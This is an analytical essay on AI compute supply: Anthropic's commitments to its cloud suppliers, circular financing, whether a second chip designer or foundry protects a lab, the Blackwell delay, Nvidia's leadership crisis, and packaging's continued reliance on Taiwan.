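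The bills due soonest are a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, and it held nearly twice the year's bill in cash and short-term investments. It can therefore pay for the first year without growing, but most of its customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, while most of its commitments to suppliers can't be cut. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a poor growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

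### Whether one dependence replaces another

Anthropic's new suppliers are in some ways harder to deal with than Nvidia. Nvidia also owns shares in Anthropic, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in it, rent it computing, buy from it and compete with it. Forlini notes that Anthropic worries these three could learn about its business from its computing orders and use this against it. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* raises the question of how long labs can rely on partners that compete with them. Broadcom doesn't sell a rival to Claude, but Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create potential conflicts of interest.

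The contracts are also long. Futurum's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* argues that the Amazon deal ties Anthropic to Amazon's chip plans for a decade. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three clouds average about $34 billion a year. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or just under $40 billion a year at that rate. If its needs stopped growing, the minimums would take up about 87% of that spending, leaving little it could threaten to move to another supplier.

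But Anthropic's needs are growing quickly, and it bargains over the additional capacity. The $34 billion is about half of the $70.7 billion due in the next year. Anthropic has also committed much of the rest, but to different suppliers and for different lengths of time, so some of it comes up for renewal each year. If Amazon offers a bad price for Trainium5, Anthropic can give the next order to Google, AMD or Nvidia. xAI, which runs only Nvidia's chips, would have to port its software to other chips first.

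The suppliers also depend on Anthropic and would hurt themselves badly by cutting it off. Analysts at the bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to take in $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. That could be more than a third of the AI chip revenue Broadcom projects for its fiscal year, which is about $115 billion. Anthropic's minimum makes up about 19% of the $578 billion of orders that Amazon's cloud business had on its books in September.

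Ownership gives the suppliers less control than the size of their investments would imply. Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake in Anthropic, and its early investments are converting into non-voting shares. Google has another source of influence, because it can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. The risk for Anthropic is that Google could withhold money when revenue is weak and bills are hardest to pay.

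TPUs are Anthropic's largest exposure. The Google contract's minimum and the chip lease total about $247 billion, and the estimate for later years raises this to between $372 billion and $397 billion. That is more than a third of Anthropic's expected payments, assuming the Google contract is mostly for TPUs. TPUs also depend on Google and Broadcom continuing to work together, and Anthropic could do little if they stopped.

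The objection is partly right. Anthropic now has obligations to several companies instead of depending on one, and most of those obligations commit it to more than an ordinary chip order would. But it can more easily refuse any one supplier's terms, which is the purpose of a second source.

### Money that goes round in a circle

The other common objection is that suppliers are paying for their own sales. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, which spends the money on Amazon's cloud. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports that Amazon had made the same kind of deal with OpenAI two months earlier, when it invested $50 billion and OpenAI committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud.

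If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it all on Amazon's computing, Amazon reports $5 billion of sales and owns more of Anthropic, but has no more cash than before. It has in effect traded computing for shares. This isn't improper, and the computing is real, but the sales figure looks the same as if an ordinary customer had paid. If many sales are like this, investors and manufacturers will overestimate demand. And if the lab fails, the supplier loses both its customer and its investment.

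The suppliers' money covers only part of Anthropic's bill. Amazon's investments and credit come to at most $33 billion, including $8 billion from 2023 to 2025, or 30% of Anthropic's minimum. Broadcom's notes could cover a third of the TPU lease, but Anthropic has to repay them with interest. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, and so far it has mostly come from customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up very little of its investors' money. In the third quarter, its revenue was 1.7 times its computing and infrastructure costs.

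The objection is stronger for OpenAI, where Amazon's investment equals half of the commitment. AMD's warrants give the customer a stake in the supplier, which ABI Research notes is the reverse of Nvidia's deals. AMD pays no cash, but once OpenAI has the shares, it can sell them to buy more GPUs, and stock-market investors would then be paying for part of AMD's sales.

Anthropic trains and serves Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips. They would work just as well if Amazon had never invested, so circular financing doesn't decide whether a lab has a second source. It does affect who loses if demand falls, and whether the supplier can afford to keep developing the chip afterwards. A lab that relies on a supplier's financing should therefore ask what would happen to the next generation of the chip if that financing stopped.

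### Chips sold outside the clouds

A lab that needs 1,000 accelerators can't get terms like these, because no chipmaker would give away shares for an order that small. Even the binding part of AMD's deals is a full gigawatt, or about $26 billion of hardware. Smaller buyers have more to gain from Google's and Amazon's moves to sell their chips outside their own clouds.

Google delivers TPUs to some customers' own data centres and now also offers them through Oracle and Crux AI, a cloud company backed by Blackstone. According to 钛媒体, Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said at a Reuters event on 1 December 2026 that Google wouldn't be the TPU's only distributor and would look for more partners. Amazon plans to begin outside sales of Trainium at the end of 2027 and has reportedly started testing Trainium systems in other companies' data centres.

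Small labs could already rent TPUs from Google. Now a lab that competes with Google, or that keeps its data in Oracle's cloud, can use them without becoming Google's direct customer. Two clouds that rent out the same TPU can also compete on service and on their own margins, but they count as only one second source because they offer the same chip.

Outside sales could also make borrowing easier. Once several companies own TPUs and Trainium systems, a lender can resell them to more buyers if a borrower fails. A small cloud might then be able to finance a few racks without a guarantee from a company like Broadcom. That will take years, because a resale market needs plenty of used chips and companies with software that runs on them.

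For now, supply will limit what small buyers get. Google already seems short of TPUs, and Anthropic is due to start receiving 5 gigawatts of them in 2027. The largest customers have secured priority by committing to minimum purchases and helping with engineering, so a lab that offers neither will probably get what is left over. Trainium won't be on sale outside Amazon's cloud in time for most of next year's orders. A small lab that wants a second source in 2027 will do better to rent chips from any cloud that has them available and doesn't require a minimum purchase.

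## What a second supplier protects against

A lab that can run its models on two makers' chips is partly protected against trouble at either one. But several of the worst possible disruptions to the chip supply would affect Nvidia and its rivals at the same time, and a second supplier wouldn't help with those.

### Which failures a rival's chips cover

| Event | Who loses supply | What would help a lab |
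|---|---|---|
| Faulty or late chip generation | One designer's customers | A second designer whose chips the lab already uses |
| Management crisis, or a court order against one company | One designer's customers | A second designer |
| Delay or outage at one data centre | Users of that site | Another cloud, even with the same chips |
| New US export rule | Buyers the rule covers | A designer outside the United States |
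| Fault or stoppage at TSMC | Nearly every designer's customers | A chip from another foundry |
| HBM shortage | Every designer's customers | Memory reserved in advance |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Nearly every designer's customers | Chips made and packaged elsewhere |

A second supplier protects against some legal bans but not others. A court order against Nvidia would leave AMD free to sell. But according to *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026), on 16 November 2026 Washington restricted the renting of American chips to Chinese companies. AMD's GPUs are American too, so the rule would stop a Chinese company from renting either maker's chips.

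One supplier can protect a lab better than two when a single site has trouble. Huang told reporters and analysts in Berlin in October 2026 that if a site is delayed, the computing goes somewhere else, because Nvidia's architecture is the standard one. Patience, who was there, found this odd from a European country's point of view, since it leaves Nvidia to decide where the chips go. The flexibility is still an advantage for a lab that only needs the computing.

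The events that hit every chip designer come from the stages of the supply chain with few suppliers. Dividing 10,000 by the Herfindahl-Hirschman score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. Akimitsu scores advanced packaging at 8,100, or about 1.2 firms. HBM comes to 2.4 firms and leading-edge lithography to exactly one. A lab that buys from four chip designers therefore still depends on little more than one packager. Akimitsu also cites Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers cause large losses for their customers, mostly when the input is specialised and hard to replace. Packaged accelerators fit that description well.

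### The late Blackwell chips

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and said it would ship in the second quarter. By the start of August, Nvidia had reportedly just told Microsoft that the chips would be delayed, by three months or more (Wong, 2024). TSMC had reportedly found a fault in a die that connects two Blackwell GPUs, so Nvidia had to revise the die and spend a few months on test production. Google had reportedly ordered more than 400,000 of the chips, worth over $10 billion, and Meta had placed a similar order (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

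Nvidia confirmed the problem later that month. It had changed the mask to improve the yield and planned to start volume production in the fourth quarter. In October, Huang said the design had worked but produced too few good chips, and called the problem "100% Nvidia's fault", Reuters reported.

Customers mostly waited for Blackwell or bought other Nvidia chips. Nvidia's older Hopper line would remain its main data-centre product for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024). Nvidia also reportedly considered a single-GPU Blackwell product to keep its promises to some customers, though the product's performance would have been a risk (AIwire, 2024). Press reports in January 2025 said that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders after early Blackwell racks overheated, and that some buyers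 took more Hopper chips instead.

If each of Google's 400,000 chips would have earned $10,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier, the three-month delay cost about $1 billion. AMD was already selling its MI300X, but few labs could have turned to it, because a rival chip could help only labs that had already ported their software. Anthropic has said that one port to an AMD chip used to take up to 12 months, four times as long as the expected delay.

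The Blackwell delay is a mild example of a chip designer failing to deliver. Nobody lost a whole year's supply, and Nvidia had an older product, Hopper, that did the same job. A lab that had designed its data centre around the new liquid-cooled racks was worse off, because Hopper servers didn't use those racks.

### Eleven days without Huang

*Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, two weeks into a scandal over his personal conduct. Nvidia lost more than $700 billion in market value on the news, according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, reportedly took over until the board could find a successor.

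Nvidia depended heavily on Huang. Until that day it had no board chair, and he set the board's agenda as chief executive. Patience expected little to change for customers in the short term, because demand doesn't depend on who runs Nvidia and the company plans its chips years ahead. But Huang was also its chief strategist, its dealmaker and its main channel to Washington and Beijing, and a finance chief couldn't easily do those jobs. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) similarly rated execution a bigger risk than near-term demand.

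Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, Nvidia's largest customer, said on 17 November that he was making sure the partnership stayed the same and that Microsoft was installing Nvidia's Rubin chips "as we speak", according to *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella praises Jensen Huang* (Herrera, 2026). Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said customers had wanted more chip suppliers before the resignation and wanted them more afterwards, but that most were waiting for things to settle, according to Sina's *黄仁勋风波发酵！微软高管直言：客户正加速寻找英伟达替代芯片* (2026). Elon Musk, whose lab xAI relies mostly on Nvidia's chips, was one of more than 158,000 people who signed an open letter calling for Huang's return, according to The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026).

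The largest moves towards Nvidia's rivals came before Jensen Huang's resignation. In October 2026 Microsoft said its own Maia chips would handle most of the AI work behind Copilot and its other products (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon*). In the last week of that month OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's TPUs (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Those decisions must have taken months to prepare, so the scandal can't explain them. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rivals* (2026) reported experts' view that the resignation created an opening for competitors, and The Information expected it to reinforce a shift that had already begun.

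On 17 November Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter, nearly $5 billion more than analysts expected. Customers usually order 12 to 18 months ahead, so the forecast reflected decisions they had made long before the crisis and is little evidence of how they reacted to it. A lab that lost confidence in Nvidia on 12 November could have started renting AMD's GPUs for tests, but it couldn't have replaced its 2027 deliveries.

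The neoclouds had more to fear, because some of them rely on Nvidia for money as well as chips. Kress was known to have opposed some of Huang's riskier financing deals. Nvidia's neocloud investments had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion over the quarter, which ended before Huang left. The company also said that its commitments take effect only once a neocloud has secured financing and its capacity is running, and that it can reduce or cancel them if this doesn't happen in time. Kress said none of this was new. Even so, Patience wrote on 18 November that the neoclouds Nvidia had helped to finance were finding it harder to raise money. AMD as a second chip supplier would help such a company only if AMD or someone else also replaced Nvidia's money.

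*‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts how the board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November, six days after ruling out his return. Nvidia said an independent committee would finish investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The company was also looking for its first chief compliance officer, so the crisis may not be over. So far, it has hurt shareholders far more than anyone waiting for chips.

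### What the insurance is worth

As an illustration, suppose that in any year each designer has a 5% chance of delivering none of the chips a lab has ordered, and that TSMC, which manufactures for both designers, has a 2% chance of being unable to supply anyone. In either case, the chips the lab already has keep running.

With one designer, the lab gets its new chips only if neither the designer nor TSMC fails. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, which leaves a 6.9% chance of getting none.

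With two designers, it gets nothing in two cases:

1. TSMC fails, which has a 2% chance.
2. TSMC is fine but both designers fail, which has a chance of 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.25%.

Together these come to about 2.2%, and TSMC accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it. A third designer would lower the figure only to 2.0%.

Nobody knows TSMC's real chance of failure, but that matters little for the decision to add a second designer. If the chance were 5% instead of 2%, the lab's risk would be 9.8% with one designer and 5.2% with two. The second designer would cut the risk by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 if TSMC's chance of failure were 2%.

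The same method works for other arrangements. Each row below assumes that the lab splits its order equally wherever it has two suppliers.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting nothing | Chance of losing at least part |
|---|---|---|
| One designer, one foundry | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| One designer, two foundries | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Two designers, one foundry | 2.2% | 11.6% |
| Two designers, each with its own foundry | 0.5% | 13.3% |
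| Two designers, each with its own foundry, but half the manufacturing risk still shared | 1.4% | 12.4% |

The last row is the closest a lab could realistically get to full independence, since two foundries would still need the same HBM makers and lithography machines. A second foundry matters less to a lab with one designer because the designer's own 5% remains, as the second row shows.

Splitting an order makes a total loss less likely but raises the chance of losing at least some chips. With two designers at TSMC, the lab has a 2.2% chance of losing all its chips and a 9.3% chance of losing exactly half. Its average loss is 2.2% plus half of 9.3%, or 6.9% of the order, the same as with one supplier.

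That exchange is worthwhile if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. Suppose a lab with no new chips for a year would fall behind its competitors and lose $5 billion, while a lab with half of them would lose $1 billion. The average yearly loss is $345 million with one supplier and about $205 million with two, a saving of $140 million. The earlier estimate for a large lab was $109 million to port its software and $28 million a year to maintain it, so a second supplier would pay for itself in the first year. If losing half the chips cost $2.5 billion instead, the average loss would be the same with one supplier or two.

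To lower the average loss as well, the lab needs spare capacity, but buying it outright is a poor deal. A lab that needs 100,000 chips might order 60,000 from each of two designers, so that it still has 60,000 if one fails. The extra 20,000 chips would cost $600 million at $30,000 each and reduce the average loss by fewer than 1,000 chips a year.

Work that can wait is a cheaper reserve. Anthropic, for example, spent most of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on research and development. Such a lab could lose half its chips and still serve every user by postponing some experiments, as long as its models could run on either maker's chips. Portable inference software is therefore probably the most valuable part of the insurance, and it is also easier to develop than portable training software.

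If its chip supplier fails, a lab can't count on buying replacements from the other designer, because every other customer would be trying to do the same. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 13 times as much computing power as AMD, so AMD would have needed to make 14 times its usual output to replace Nvidia's and still serve its own customers. Only a lab that already had a contract and qualified chips would have much protection.

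The chance of losing a whole year's supply is probably about 5%, or even lower, but ordinary delays are far more likely. Blackwell, Nvidia's Kyber rack and Microsoft's Maia 200 have all run late. A second supplier will usually help a lab with delays like these.

### Moving a chip to another foundry

Alternatives to Nvidia often increase the industry's dependence on TSMC. Microsoft's next chip, Maia 300, is due in 2027, and Sina reports that Microsoft has arranged TSMC capacity for more than 300,000 units.

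Sending the same design to Samsung instead isn't straightforward. A chip starts as a description of its logic, which engineers can reuse for any factory. But each foundry has its own rules for how small and how close together the transistors and wires can be, and its own library of ready-drawn circuits that follow those rules. Moving the chip therefore takes several steps:

1. Engineers lay out the whole chip again with the new foundry's library and check that signals still arrive on time.
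2. They replace the circuits that connect to HBM and to other chips, which depend closely on the electrical behaviour of one process.
3. The new foundry makes a new set of masks and a first batch.
4. The designer tests the chips and qualifies the package again, because dies of a different size or shape may not fit the old one.

By the earlier estimates, first silicon and testing alone take 6 to 12 months. Including the new layout, a move would probably take one to two years.

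Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9, the processor in its 2015 iPhone. TSMC's version was about 9% larger, but both ran the same software, and Apple put the difference in battery life at 2 to 3%. Elon Musk said in 2025 that both foundries would also make Tesla's AI5 chip, in slightly different versions because each turns a design into a physical chip in its own way. A small difference is harmless in a phone or a car, but in a training run thousands of chips have to wait for the slowest one, so a lab might need to keep the two versions in separate clusters.

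Using two foundries for different products doesn't protect the supply of either product if its foundry stops production. In 2020 Nvidia had TSMC make its data-centre GPU and Samsung make most of the gaming GPUs from the same generation. If TSMC had stopped production, Samsung couldn't have made the data-centre chip without a new layout.

### The possible second foundries

Samsung has the clearest AI contract of any chipmaker other than TSMC. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to pay it $16.5 billion through 2033 to make chips, including the AI6, at a new factory in Taylor, Texas. The AI6 is mainly for Tesla's own cars, robots and computers, so other labs can't buy it. Groq, the inference-chip company whose technology Nvidia later licensed, chose Samsung as its manufacturer in 2023. Samsung also makes HBM, so it could in principle supply both the processor and the memory.

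Intel has modern factories in the United States but few outside customers for its newest processes. TSMC made Intel's own Gaudi 3 accelerator. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would make a chip on Intel's 18A process, but it chose TSMC to make its Maia 200 accelerator. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and to use its general-purpose processors, but it did not commit to having Intel manufacture any GPUs. Intel's best chance of a role in accelerators may be packaging. Its EMIB process competes with TSMC's CoWoS, and it has a packaging plant in New Mexico.

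**TSMC's own plants in Arizona** already make AI chips. The first plant began volume production on a 4-nanometre process in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. That process can't make newer chips designed for 3 or 2 nanometres, such as AMD's MI355X and MI455X. TSMC planned to begin 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027. Like the two factories Intel offered IBM, these plants can protect against damage to a wafer factory in Taiwan, but not against a fault in a TSMC process or a rise in TSMC's prices.

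### What still goes back to Taiwan

TSMC has been sending Blackwell wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, which combines the dies with memory, mostly from South Korea, to make accelerators. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, and the packaging firm Amkor broke ground on one there in October 2025, with production due to start in early 2028. Until plants like these open, a blockade of Taiwan would leave almost nowhere to package Arizona's dies. Intel could package some, but only after designers had adapted their chips to EMIB, Intel's packaging technology.

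Earthquakes have been a relatively small danger. In April 2024, Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years forced TSMC to evacuate some of its factories, but the company estimated the damage at about NT$3 billion (some $90 million), less than a day's revenue. A blockade or a war would be much worse, and there is no recent precedent for how long the factories could run without imported gas, chemicals and spare parts.

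Price isn't the main obstacle to manufacturing outside Taiwan. AMD's Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. If wafers make up a fifth of an accelerator's production cost, a 20% rise in wafer prices adds 4% to that cost. Nvidia spends about $25 on production for every $100 of sales, so it would need to charge only $1 more per $100 to cover the difference.

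Spare capacity is much harder to arrange than the extra money. A designer that has qualified Samsung but buys no wafers from it has a tested layout but no production. If TSMC stopped, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Apple and Qualcomm would all want Samsung's and Intel's lines at once. Only designers that had already been buying part of their supply from another foundry every year, even when TSMC's chips were better, would have chips to sell.
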